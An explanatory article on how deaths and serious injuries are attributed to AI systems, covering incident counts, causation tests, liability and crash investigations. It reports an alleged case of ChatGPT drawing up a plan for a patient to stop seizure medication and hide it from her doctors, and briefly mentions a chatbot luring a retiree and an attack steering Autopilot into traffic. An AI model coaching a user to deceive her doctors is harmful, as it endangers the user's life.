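# How deaths and serious injuries are attributed to AI systems

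## What it means to say that an AI system caused a death

Attributing a death to an AI system means working out whether the system contributed to it, and how much. These systems include software that steers cars, chatbots, hospital alarms and programs that rank patients for transplants. People design, buy and supervise all of them, so a death usually has human causes alongside anything the software contributed.

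Several people and organisations publish counts of such deaths that are hard to reconcile. LLMDeathCount, a website about deaths that followed conversations with chatbots, listed 23 between March 2023 and February 2026, most of them suicides, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *LLM death toll hits 23 after man dies*. Tuovinen's survey *Death by AI*, presented in 2025, searched three public databases for fatal and near-fatal incidents and found more than 50 with robots, a category that includes self-driving cars, but only two suicides with a suspected link to a chatbot. The dataset *Tesla Deaths* (2022) covers every fatal accident involving a Tesla and separately counts those in which Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, was on or someone claimed it was.

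Some of the spread comes from differences in subject, but counts also differ between databases for the same subject and year. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that a search for incidents involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025 returned 12 matches in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection, and 77 in a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries.

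No official body appears to keep an overall total. The regional news outlet Milwaukee Independent states that no government agency, international watchdog or industry group has a public database of deaths attributable to AI, and the nearest candidates are consistent with this. Visitors can filter the OECD monitor for "Physical (death)", but it is an automated scan of news coverage and does not represent the organisation's official views. The AI Incident Database indexes "harms or near harms" of every kind. Governments do count deaths within particular sectors. In October 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reported 11 new deaths in crashes of vehicles with automated technology, according to Fortune's *Tesla cars involved in 10 of the 11 new crash deaths* (2022). The attempts at a general death toll are private. Manifund's *deathbench.com*, a funding appeal by one software entrepreneur,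 proposes an index of all deaths "caused by AI" because its author knew of no well-maintained one.

There is also no shared threshold for calling an incident serious. A serious incident is one that a law or organization defines as grave enough to be reported or classed separately. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, includes any death but leaves each jurisdiction free to define seriousness differently.

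Disaster statisticians face this problem too. Srikanth and Petley point out that people counting landslide deaths must first decide what the event was, which deaths it caused, how directly it caused them, and on what evidence.

### Four questions about one death

"AI caused this death" can be an answer to any of four questions:

- Involvement: was an AI system in use when the harm occurred, whether or not it made a difference?
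- Contribution: would the harm probably not have occurred, or have been less serious, had the system behaved differently or been absent?
- Fault: did a person or organisation fall short of how they ought to have acted?
- Liability: does the law of the place make somebody pay damages or face punishment?

Involvement is the easiest to record, and official data mostly record nothing more. Under a 2021 US order, as Electrek explains, carmakers must report a crash if a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact and someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. (Driver assistance steers and brakes, but a person must supervise it; automated driving performs the whole driving task.) The order could cover a crash in which a drunk driver hits a car from behind at a red light. Adverse-event reports, which notify a regulator that a patient was harmed, or might have been, while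 a product was in use, also record only involvement. Sometimes even involvement is in doubt. Tuovinen found many Tesla entries in which it was unclear whether Autopilot had been on.

To decide whether a factor contributed to a harm, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without that factor. The imagined situation without the factor is called the counterfactual, and the usual test, known as the but-for test, is whether the harm would still have happened in it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the investigator has to argue for it from logs, similar cases, or what is known about the disease or road involved.

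Whether an AI system was involved in a death, whether it contributed, who was at fault and who is legally liable are separate questions, as one crash shows. OECD's *Event Registry data*, a methods note for the OECD monitor, uses as its example sentence a news report of a Tesla with Autopilot on that failed to stop at a junction, hit a parked car and killed 22-year-old Naibel Leon. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* gives the company's account of what appears to be the same crash. According to Tesla, Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph, but the driver was holding it at 60 with the accelerator, and the car displayed a warning that cruise control would not brake. The driver accepted responsibility for driving safely. Tesla is not a neutral source, but even if its account is entirely accurate, it establishes only that Autopilot was involved and the driver was at fault. Autopilot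 may still have contributed, because a system that refused to run on that road, or did more to make the driver look up, might have prevented the death. The driver's admission also doesn't settle whether Tesla is liable, since a court can hold two parties responsible for one crash.

### An invented case: the missed sepsis

A hypothetical case is useful here because the facts of real cases are disputed. A hospital uses software that reads patients' pulse, temperature and blood tests and raises an alert when it calculates a high risk of sepsis. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill quickly. One night a patient develops sepsis and the software gives no alert. The nurse on duty is covering too many beds and misses the signs, and the patient dies. Managers had earlier cut the number of nurses and switched off an older backup alarm that sounded whenever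 a reading crossed a fixed limit.

Each party could have done something else:

- The software could have given an alert. Its developer could have set it to warn at a lower level of risk, at the price of more false alarms, or tested it on patients more like this hospital's.
- The nurse could have spotted the signs and called a doctor, which would have been a good deal easier with fewer beds.
- The managers could have kept the nurses or left the old alarm running. They could also have found out how often the software missed cases before relying on it.

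The software was running, so it was involved, but whether it contributed to the death depends on which counterfactual one picks. If the alert had worked that night, the nurse would probably have called a doctor and the patient would probably have lived. Another counterfactual is a hospital that never bought the software. If the managers cut staff and switched off the old alarm because they trusted the new system, the patient would probably have lived there too. If they were saving money and would have made the same cuts anyway, the patient would still have died. The choice of counterfactual greatly affects tallies of deaths attributed to AI. Someone who compares with a perfect system will attribute every missed case to AI, while someone who compares with no system will count only the patients who would have done better without it.

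The nurse and the managers can also pass the but-for test. Finding that the software was a cause does not make the staffing cuts any less of a cause, and the contributions do not have to add up to 100%. Harder cases, such as one in which the nurse would have been too busy to act on an alert even if one had come, need the more formal tests that philosophers and lawyers have developed.

Contributing to a death does not always mean being at fault for it. Suppose the developer had stated honestly that the software catches eight cases in ten, and this patient was one it missed. The software contributed to the death, but its developer may have done nothing wrong. Managers who knew that figure and removed the backup anyway seem much more blameworthy. The nurse's oversight also contributed, though many people would hesitate to blame someone in that position. Legal liability can differ from both causation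 and fault. In many legal systems an employer pays for an employee's negligence, so the hospital might owe damages for the nurse's mistake whether or not the managers were at fault.

### How AI use leads to physical harm

In the sepsis case, the harm came from a missing warning. Software can also lead to harm in other ways, which differ in how many human decisions come between the software and the injury.

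The shortest is a machine that acts: a car that hits a pedestrian, or a weapon that fires.

Other systems give people advice. In a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026), the parents of Bowen Wan allege that, before she died, ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors. Navigation apps also give advice, and Tuovinen counts deaths of people who followed their directions.

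Software also makes decisions about people, or shapes the decisions that officials make. The cases Tuovinen groups under "essential services" include a ranking of patients waiting for liver transplants, an identity check for welfare payments and a staffing algorithm in a chain of care homes, though AI's role is not clear in all of them. Some systems in the same group are meant to give warnings, such as a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The harm in these cases comes from a missing warning, which counts as a failure only because somebody was relying on the system to give one.

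Whether an AI system caused a death is most open to dispute when the system acted by persuading someone. OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) is the monitor's entry on a retiree who set out to meet a woman who was in fact a chatbot, suffered an injury and died. The entry is automatically labelled as a case in which use of the chatbot "directly led" to his death. That wording seems too strong, and "contributed" would be easier to defend, because his own decision to travel and the injury itself came between his use of the chatbot and his death.

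Finally, people misuse AI, for instance by getting a chatbot's help with a violent crime. Misuse overlaps with the other routes, since a misused system still has to act, advise or persuade.

A route describes how the harm reached the victim, but not what went wrong or whether anyone intended harm. The most useful scheme for classifying these comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) derived six mechanisms from more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three of the six involve an intention to harm.

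| Mechanism | Intended? | What happens | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes, by developer and user | The system does the harmful job its makers built it for | Software for selecting military targets |
| Misuse | Yes, by the user | Someone turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions | Planning an assault with a general-purpose chatbot |
| Attack on an AI system | Yes, by the attacker | A cyberattack changes what the system does | Researchers showed they could make Tesla's Autopilot veer into oncoming traffic |
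| AI failure | No | The system makes an error, malfunctions or gives biased output | The sepsis software gives no alert |
| Failure of human oversight | No | The person supervising does not catch the problem | A driver has stopped watching the road |
| Integration harm | No | A working system does damage because of the setting people put it into | A hospital drops other safeguards once it has the software |

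The same route can involve several mechanisms. When a car with driver assistance crashes, the software may have misread the road and the driver may have stopped paying attention. Hoffmann cites NHTSA's finding that in many crashes Autopilot handed control back less than one second before impact, so the driver can hardly be blamed for what happened in that last second. The sepsis case combines AI failure with failed oversight, and arguably with integration harm if the managers made their cuts because of the software. Hoffmann accepts that mechanisms overlap and that intention is a matter of degree, with negligence and recklessness falling between unintentional and intentional harm. Doubtful cases count as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent.

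The distinction between an AI system that fails and one that works as intended matters most for war. The headline of Reason's *AI is already killing people—and governments are to blame* (2026) refers to militaries that use AI for surveillance and targeting. When such a system works as intended, it helps kill people whom someone meant to kill. Adding those deaths to deaths from crashes and missed diagnoses gives a total that depends on the number of wars as well as the safety of AI. Tuovinen found about 15 incidents with robotic weapons or other military AI, and in almost all of them a human operator had decided to attack.

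Definitions also differ on how close the connection has to be. Hoffmann requires a "direct link" between the system's behaviour and the harm. This must allow for a human in between, because Hoffmann's list includes failures of oversight. Perset and Aranda's OECD definition is wider. It requires only that development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, so it could cover a death several steps removed from any output.

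### What counts as an AI system

A tally also depends on how its compilers define AI. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. By that definition, the sepsis software is AI if it learned its risk scores from past patients. The old alarm with its fixed limits probably is not, although it did much the same job. If the old alarm had failed instead, the patient's death could have been left out of AI statistics.

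The monitor's method before November 2024 was much looser. Under OECD documentation from that period, a system counted as AI whenever an algorithm took over part of a decision, even if the algorithm was a very simple statistical credit score. The old alarm might well qualify as AI by that standard.

Robots cause the most confusion. Schneier on Security's *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023) cites 41 recorded deaths from workplace robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017, and openly mixes robots that are "intelligent" with robots that are not. It also mentions a robotic anti-aircraft cannon that killed nine South African soldiers in 2007, possibly because of a software fault, and a patient who died after robot-assisted surgery. Tuovinen notes that industrial robots typically follow traditional programming and that a human surgeon controls a surgical robot remotely, so a substantial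 portion of the "robot" incidents in the databases involve no AI. Loose language adds to the confusion. The Schneier essay quotes a book that says a factory robot in 1981 "determined" that pushing a worker into a machine was the efficient way to remove a threat, but a robot running a fixed program does not make such judgments.

Leaving these deaths out of an AI tally only keeps the count from growing with the number of ordinary machines. It does not mean the deaths matter less.

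### One death and many deaths

Everything so far concerns a single case. How AI affects the number of deaths in a population is a separate question, and one answer can be clear when the other isn't. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was one of more than 36,000 traffic deaths that year (The Washington Times, 2023). Investigators could examine what that car did, but no single crash can show whether self-driving cars make roads safer.

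Population questions need rates. Say that 10,000 sepsis patients pass through hospitals with the warning software in a year and 2,200 of them die, while in comparable hospitals without it 2,000 die out of 10,000. (The figures are invented.) The 10,000 patients are the denominator, the amount of use by which one divides a count to get a rate. The 20% death rate without the software is the base rate, meaning how often the harm occurs anyway. The relative risk (RR) is the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people:

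RR = 22% ÷ 20% = 1.1

The excess fraction is the share of deaths among the exposed that goes beyond what one would expect without the exposure:

(RR − 1) ÷ RR = 0.1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 9%, or 200 of the 2,200 deaths

This holds only if the two groups of hospitals are alike. If the hospitals that bought the software also had sicker patients, some or all of the 200 deaths were unrelated to the software.

Even with a perfect comparison, nobody can tell from these figures which 200 patients they were. For one patient, the relevant quantity is the probability of causation, the chance that this person would not have died without the exposure. The excess fraction, here 9%, is only a minimum for the average probability among those who died, and it equals that average only if the software never saved anyone. If the software saved 300 patients through early alerts, it must have contributed to 500 of the 2,200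 deaths, and the average probability of causation is 500 ÷ 2,200, or about 23%.

The same arithmetic applies to the difference between the gross count, which is the harms to which AI contributed, and the net effect, which subtracts the harms it prevented. If only 1,800 patients in the example died in the hospitals with the software, it might have saved 300 patients and contributed to 100 deaths. A headline about 100 deaths and a press release about 200 lives saved would both be correct, and the patient in the invented case could be among the 100. The gross count can't be calculated from the death rates alone, because 400 saved and 200 lost would also result in 1,800 deaths. Finding the 100 deaths requires reviewing individual cases, but a review of only the fatal cases would not identify the 300 patients who were saved.

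## Theories of causation when several parties contribute

The but-for test is by far the most common explicit test of factual causation in English-speaking courts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. It is appealing because it tests whether somebody's action made a difference. But it can give strange results when several things go wrong at once, which is common when an AI system fails somewhere that has other safeguards.

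Three versions of the invented sepsis case show where the trouble lies.

- The double miss: either an alert or a proper check by the nurse would have saved the patient. The software stays silent and the nurse misses the signs.
- The busy nurse: the signs are too faint for anyone to notice without an alert, and the nurse has no time to act on one. The patient needed both an alert and a free nurse, and had neither.
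- The wrong drug: the software stays silent, and the untreated sepsis would kill the patient by morning. At midnight a colleague injects the wrong drug, which kills the patient within minutes.

In the double miss, correcting either failure prevents the death, so both pass the but-for test. The case of the busy nurse is harder because neither failure passes. Nobody would have acted on an alert if the software had raised one, and a free nurse would have had no alert to act on. The test therefore leaves the infection as the only cause of death. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and their standard example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either would have been enough alone. Judges have generally found it absurd to conclude that neither fire burned the house.

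The wrong drug is a case of pre-emption, in which one cause produces the outcome before another can. The drug clearly killed the patient, but the patient would have died by morning without it.

One repair is to ask whether the patient would have died at the same time without the drug. That makes the drug a cause, and the test has to refer to time in some way regardless, because everyone dies eventually. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that anyone who may add details to the description of a harm can make anything necessary for it, even the victim's hat. They also describe a desert traveller whose water has been poisoned by one enemy. A second enemy, unaware of the poison, empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. Emptying the canteen caused the death, even if the traveller lived longer than they would have after drinking the poison.

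### The NESS test

Wright's own solution is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without it. The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré had the basic idea in 1959, and Wright developed and named it in 1985.

In the example of the two fires, one such set contains the first fire, oxygen, dry fuel and a house. This set leaves out the second fire, but using it doesn't require anyone to suppose that the second fire never happened. A matching set contains the second fire instead of the first, so both fires are causes.

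The same reasoning applies to the case of the busy nurse. Sepsis, signs too faint to notice and the missing alert were together sufficient for the death, but the first two alone were not. Sepsis and the lack of a free nurse form another sufficient set, so the missing alert and the lack of a free nurse are both causes. In the wrong-drug case, death from sepsis required the patient to be alive towards morning, but the patient had already died. That set was never complete, so the software's failure to give an alert did not cause the death.

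A tally based on the but-for test would count the busy-nurse death under neither the software nor staffing, while one based on NESS would count it under both.

Wright and Puppe disagree about how the test applies to small contributions. If one polluter releases enough to cause an injury and another releases half as much, Wright counts both as causes and Puppe counts only the first. The computer scientist Halpern (2014) raises a deeper objection in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, arguing that nobody has properly defined "sufficient". In one of Wright's examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can act. Wright says the poisoning and drinking are sufficient only if Pamela is also alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern replies that they were already sufficient for her death, because she would die whether or not David shot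 her.

Wright and Puppe answer that every step of the causal process must have actually taken place, and that a guarantee of the outcome is not enough. That seems right, but an investigator must already know the process to apply this test. For a missed sepsis alert, that includes knowing whether the particular patient would have survived with prompt treatment.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause

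Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, start from a model instead. The investigator chooses some variables and writes equations for how they affect each other. Let S be 1 if the software is silent, N be 1 if the nurse fails to respond or check, and D be 1 if the patient dies. Then:

Double miss: D = min(S, N), so death requires both failures

Busy nurse: D = max(S, N), so either failure is enough

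An event is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the harm both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other variables, known as a contingency, under which changing the event would have removed the harm. Under the same contingency, if the event stays as it was, the harm must still occur, even if one puts variables on the causal path back to the values they really had.
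3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. (Silent software plus a sneezing nurse does not count.)

The but-for test is the special case in which the contingency is what actually happened. In the example of the busy nurse, the contingency is that the nurse was free. An alert would then have saved the patient, and without one the patient would have died, so the lack of an alert is a cause. By the same reasoning, the nurse's lack of time is also a cause.

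The second half of condition 2 deals with pre-emption. In the wrong-drug case, if nobody had injected the drug, the patient's life would have depended on the software. But sepsis did not actually kill the patient, and if one holds that fact fixed, the patient survives without the drug even though the software stayed silent. The silence therefore fails the condition. This only works if the model has a variable for what the patient died of. Halpern compares this to evidence in a murder trial about which side a bullet entered from. In a hospital, the evidence might be a post-mortem or the times in the drug record. Without such evidence, no definition can separate the two causes.

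Whether a party caused the harm always depends on the causal model used. Halpern discusses two factories that discharge 15 and 13 units of waste when 14 are enough to do damage. If the first factory can only discharge everything or nothing, the second did not cause the damage. If the first could have released 4 units, the second did cause it. People must then argue about which model is better, and Halpern regards this as an advantage. But two competent investigators can still reach different verdicts on the same death without either making a mistake in logic.

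### Degree of responsibility

The definition so far is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale. A factor that is not a cause has degree of responsibility 0. A factor that is a cause has degree

1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables one would have to change before the harm depended on this factor alone. In an election won 6–5, every winning vote was already decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has degree 1. If the vote was 11–0, five other people would have had to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6.

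In the double miss, the software and the nurse each have degree 1. In the busy-nurse case, the software's silence makes a difference only if the nurse is free, so k is 1 and each has degree 1/2. If there was also no doctor on duty, and this too was enough for the patient to die, each of the three failures would have degree 1/3. This makes the measure awkward for holding organisations to account, because the more safeguards a hospital has let decay, the lower each failure's degree of responsibility.

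Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests alternatives, such as halving responsibility with each extra change or giving the variables different weights.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear given what they knew. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, that one has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If none of them knows who has the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10. One can also calculate blame from what people ought to have known. A developer who never learned that the sepsis software misses older patients has no blame based on what they knew, but may have a lot based on what they ought to have known if ordinary testing would have revealed the problem.

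### Omissions and baselines

A warning system usually does harm by failing to do something, which makes the counterfactual harder to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a sailor who fell from a tug and drowned after somebody had destroyed the life preserver. It is unclear whether anyone would have thought to throw it, or thrown it far enough. The counterfactual also depends on whether the destruction is replaced with a life preserver in perfect order or one that heavy seas had wrecked anyway.

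There is also no limit to how many omissions could count as causes. Halpern imagines a hospital with 100 doctors in which the one assigned to Billy forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could treat him, but none does. Similarly, every warning system that the sepsis patient's hospital never bought also gave no alert.

Halpern's solution, developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, is to rank situations by how normal they are and to consider only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. Doctors normally treat their own patients and leave other doctors' patients alone, so only the assigned doctor's failure to treat the patient is a cause.

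"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what a rule requires, and for AI the two can conflict. The sepsis software described earlier catches eight cases in ten, as its developer promised. Because it usually issues an alert when a patient has sepsis, a missing alert is abnormal in the first sense and counts as a cause. But Halpern also says that if a seat belt meets the legal standard and breaks under extreme force, people would blame the circumstances and not the belt. By that reasoning, software that performs as promised is not a cause, and the managers who removed the backup are. Halpern admits that a modeller can defeat any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking of what is normal. Investigators who report whether a missing alert contributed to a death therefore need to state what they treated as normal.

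### The tests that courts use

Lawyers usually divide causation into two parts. The first, cause in fact, is whether the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm, and courts normally apply the but-for test to decide it. The second, proximate cause, is whether the connection is close enough to justify liability.

For cases like the merging fires, the American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise US law, long recommended asking whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under this test, jurors can follow their intuition but have no method for deciding. *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand, 2019) quotes the legal scholar Dobbs, who called it "not so much a test as an incantation". In *Doull v. Foster*, a medical negligence case, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2021) found the test needlessly confusing and stopped using it, even where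 several causes are each sufficient. The court kept the test for lawsuits over toxic substances (Creedon and Gazda, 2021, *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor*).

Wright and Puppe stress that, whichever test a court uses, the court should apply it to the wrongful part of the defendant's conduct. If a developer wrongly skipped testing an alert system on older patients, and the system missed one who then died, the court should ask whether a properly tested version would have flagged that patient. If it would not have, the claim can fail even though an alert would have saved the patient's life.

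Proximate cause has no precise definition. Judges say the harm must be foreseeable, or not too remote, or not a freak coincidence, and these tests can give different results. Some rules are clearer. A defendant is liable even if the harm happened only because the victim was already unusually fragile, but not if an extraordinarily large natural event later helped cause it.

Another person's later act can also break the chain of causation. In Halpern's example, Anne carelessly spills petrol and Bob drops a cigarette in it. Anne is still a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but in law she is not if he acted maliciously. To break the chain, the later person must generally act voluntarily, with serious culpability rather than carelessness, and without a motive that the defendant supplied. A nurse who overlooks the signs of sepsis is at most careless, so the oversight would not normally break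 the chain between the software's developer and the harm. The condition about motive matters most when software has persuaded someone to act.

Courts also treat omissions differently. They usually impose no liability for failing to prevent a harm unless the defendant had a special relationship with the victim, had taken on the task or had created the danger. A hospital has clearly taken on the care of its patients, but it is more debatable whether a software company has. When two omissions were each enough to cause the harm, courts mostly hold neither party liable, even if both had a duty to act. It's therefore quite possible that nobody is liable in the busy-nurse case, although two people who each start a fire sufficient to cause the harm are both liable. This is a serious gap for software whose only function is to give warnings. The managers who switched off the old alarm are more likely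 to be liable, since courts often treat someone who disables a safeguard as having caused the harm it would have prevented.

### Why shares need not add up to 100%

When a software alert fails and a nurse also fails to check properly, either a working alert or a proper check would have prevented the patient's death. The death can therefore be attributed 100% to the software and 100% to the nurse. These figures don't need to add up to 100%, because each describes the effect of correcting one failure alone. Similarly, courts often hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the full damages, although juries may also divide fault into percentages.

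*Educational note* describes an epidemiological model that Kenneth Rothman published in 1976, in which a disease occurs once a person has accumulated a full set of "component causes" that are together sufficient. For a heart attack in a younger woman, one set might include smoking and oral contraceptives, while an older man might have a heart attack through a different set. People usually draw each set as a pie with the components as slices. If any slice is missing, that pie doesn't produce the disease. A necessary component appears in every pie for a disease. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the example of the tuberculosis bacterium, which is necessary for tuberculosis.

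The shares of deaths attributed to different causes in a population can also add up to more than 100%. Suppose that, of 100 sepsis deaths, 50 needed both a silent alarm and a missed check, 20 needed a silent alarm but no missed check, 10 needed a missed check but no silent alarm, and 20 needed neither. If no other pie would have been completed instead, working alarms would have prevented 70 deaths and proper checks 60, which adds up to 130%. Nor can the share due to some factors be subtracted from 100% to find the share due to the rest, because both can be slices of the same pie. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how people made this mistake with breast cancer, taking a figure of about 25% for the main known risk factors to imply that 75% of the disease had no known cause.

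Sometimes people need shares that add up to 100%, such as when they split a bill or combine tallies without counting a death twice. One way to get them is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. The calculation goes through every order in which the failures could happen one at a time and, for each order, attributes the death to the failure that makes it inevitable. A party's share is the fraction of orders in which that failure is theirs. In the double miss, the second failure always makes the death inevitable, and each party comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 50%. In the busy-nurse case, the first failure makes it inevitable, and each party again gets 50%.

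The table compares the answers. For the wrong drug, the harm in question is death by morning.

| Case | But-for test | NESS and Halpern–Pearl | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double miss | Software and nurse | Software and nurse | 1 each | 50% each |
| Busy nurse | Neither | Software and nurse | 1/2 each | 50% each |
| Wrong drug | Neither | Drug only | Drug 1/2 or 1, software 0 | 50% each |

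The drug's degree depends on which contingencies the modeller allows. The Shapley shares are the same in all three rows, although correcting one failure would have saved the patient only in the first row. In the third row, they attribute half of the poisoning to software that played no part in it. This happens because the calculation uses only the final outcome of each combination of failures, not how the patient died.

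The shares also depend on which contributors the analyst lists. If the analyst adds the disabled backup alarm to the double miss as a third necessary failure, the software's share drops from a half to a third. If the analyst also lists the staffing cuts separately, it drops to a quarter, even though the software did nothing different. The method assumes that every order deserves equal weight, that parties with interchangeable effects deserve equal shares, and that the analyst knows what would have happened under every combination of failures. Above all, it assumes that the shares must total exactly one death, which is a reasonable accounting rule that the analyst chooses rather than a fact an investigation could discover.

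### From excess deaths to the probability of causation

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die in hospitals that use the sepsis software, and 80 of 1,000 comparable patients die elsewhere. The relative risk (RR) is 1.25, and the excess fraction (1 − 1/RR) is 20%.

Climate scientists use the same formula for extreme weather. A result of 20% does not mean that each of the 100 patients had a 20% chance of having died because of the software. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes this inference as a common fallacy. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins explained why by distinguishing excess cases, which are the surplus in the count, from etiologic cases, which are all those in which the exposure played a causal part. There can be many more etiologic cases than excess cases.

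An exposure can bring forward a death that would have happened soon anyway, and the excess fraction can miss this. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two exposed people, A and B, and an unexposed twin for each. A dies during the study, and A's twin dies later but before the study ends. B and B's twin both survive. Each group has one death, so the relative risk is 1 and the excess fraction is zero, even though the exposure hastened A's death.

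The other reason came up with the invented hospitals: if the software also saves patients, it must have contributed to more deaths than the excess. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much uncertainty this creates. The reasoning is easiest to follow if one sorts the 1,000 exposed patients by what would happen to them with and without the software:

| Group | With the software | Without it | Number |
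|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | Dies | Dies | a |
| Harmed | Dies | Lives | b |
| Saved | Lives | Dies | c |
| Safe | Lives | Lives | d |

Nobody can observe which group a patient is in. But 100 patients died with the software, so a + b = 100. If the comparison is fair, 80 would have died without it, so a + c = 80. Subtracting one equation from the other gives b = 20 + c. The average probability of causation (PC) among those who died is the share of them who were harmed:

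PC = b ÷ 100 = (20 + c) ÷ 100

The number saved, c, could be anything from 0 to 80, so the probability of causation could be anything from 20% to 100%. Tian and Pearl's general bounds, where p₁ is the death rate with the exposure and p₀ the rate without it, are:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ ≤ PC ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) ÷ p₁

When p₁ is greater than p₀, the lower bound is the excess fraction. The probability of causation equals the excess fraction if c is zero, that is, if the exposure never saves anybody. This condition, called monotonicity, is often plausible for a poison but usually not for an AI system. People install sepsis software because it should save some patients, and a driver-assistance system that causes one crash may prevent another.

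Data seldom settle whether monotonicity holds. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) points out that data can refute it, if the exposed group does better overall, but that a result in the expected direction typically doesn't confirm it. Weaker assumptions can still help. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) describes one that allows the exposure to save people, but no more than some small proportion of the population. If the software saved at most 1% of the 1,000 patients, c is at most 10, and the probability of causation lies between 20% and 30%. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) drops the assumption that each person's outcome, with or without the exposure, is fixed in advance. Monotonicity then means that the exposure never lowers anyone's chance of the harm.

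Combining experimental and observational data can narrow the range much further. Tian and Pearl use a hypothetical lawsuit over a painkiller as an example. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people who receive the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who don't, so the drug looks nearly harmless. Among people who choose for themselves whether to take it, 2 of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users, so it looks beneficial.

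But according to the trial, if none of those 2,000 people had taken the drug, 14 per 1,000 would have died, or 28 in all. The non-users account for all 28, so neither of the two users who died would have died without the drug, and the probability of causation is 100%. The trial alone gives an excess fraction of only 12.5%. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and the calculation ignores sampling error, but the method is sound. Applying it to an AI system would require both a randomised trial and good records of deaths among people who chose to use the system and people who chose not to.

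### Does a relative risk above 2 mean "more likely than not"?

In most civil cases the claimant must show that causation is more likely than not. Courts have often turned this into a rule that the relative risk must be above 2, because a relative risk of 2 corresponds to a 50% probability of causation (1 − 1/2).

The rule is fairly reliable in one direction. If the groups are truly comparable, a relative risk above 2 puts the average probability of causation above 50%, and Tian and Pearl's bounds show that this is true even without monotonicity. That average still may not apply to a particular claimant. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a commentary on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, adds the condition that nothing else about the person makes causation more or less likely. If the sepsis software misses mainly older patients, an average over all ages is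 a poor estimate for someone who was 25.

The rule does not work in reverse. A relative risk below 2 does not show that causation is unlikely, because the excess fraction is only a lower bound on the probability of causation. A court that dismisses a claim because the relative risk is 1.5 is treating that minimum as an estimate. The relative risk was about 1.14 in the painkiller trial, even though the drug had certainly killed the two users, and it was 1 in the example with the twins.

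Wright and Puppe argue that a court should come to believe that the defendant's conduct caused this particular injury, and that a statistical probability should not decide the case because it is not a belief about what happened. They accept that some courts, when proof is impossible, make defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the injury, but regard this as second-best justice.

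Proportions work much better than a threshold for counting deaths. A threshold of 2 would attribute none of the 100 deaths with a relative risk of 1.25 to the software. The right number is 20, assuming for simplicity that the software saved nobody and hastened no other deaths. If the relative risk were 2.5, the threshold would attribute all 100, when the right number is 60.

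## Crash investigations and the trials that follow

Relative risks describe groups, but courts and safety agencies usually want to know what happened to one person. Investigators can often find this out after a car crash because many cars now record what their sensors detected, what their software did and sometimes where the driver was looking. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, produces the most detailed reconstructions in the United States.

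### How an NTSB investigation works

The board's job is to prevent future accidents. It publishes a statement of probable cause, a list of contributing factors, and recommendations to companies and governments. It does not decide who was at fault or who must pay. Under its rules, investigations are fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties". Federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so lawyers have to prove the same facts again.

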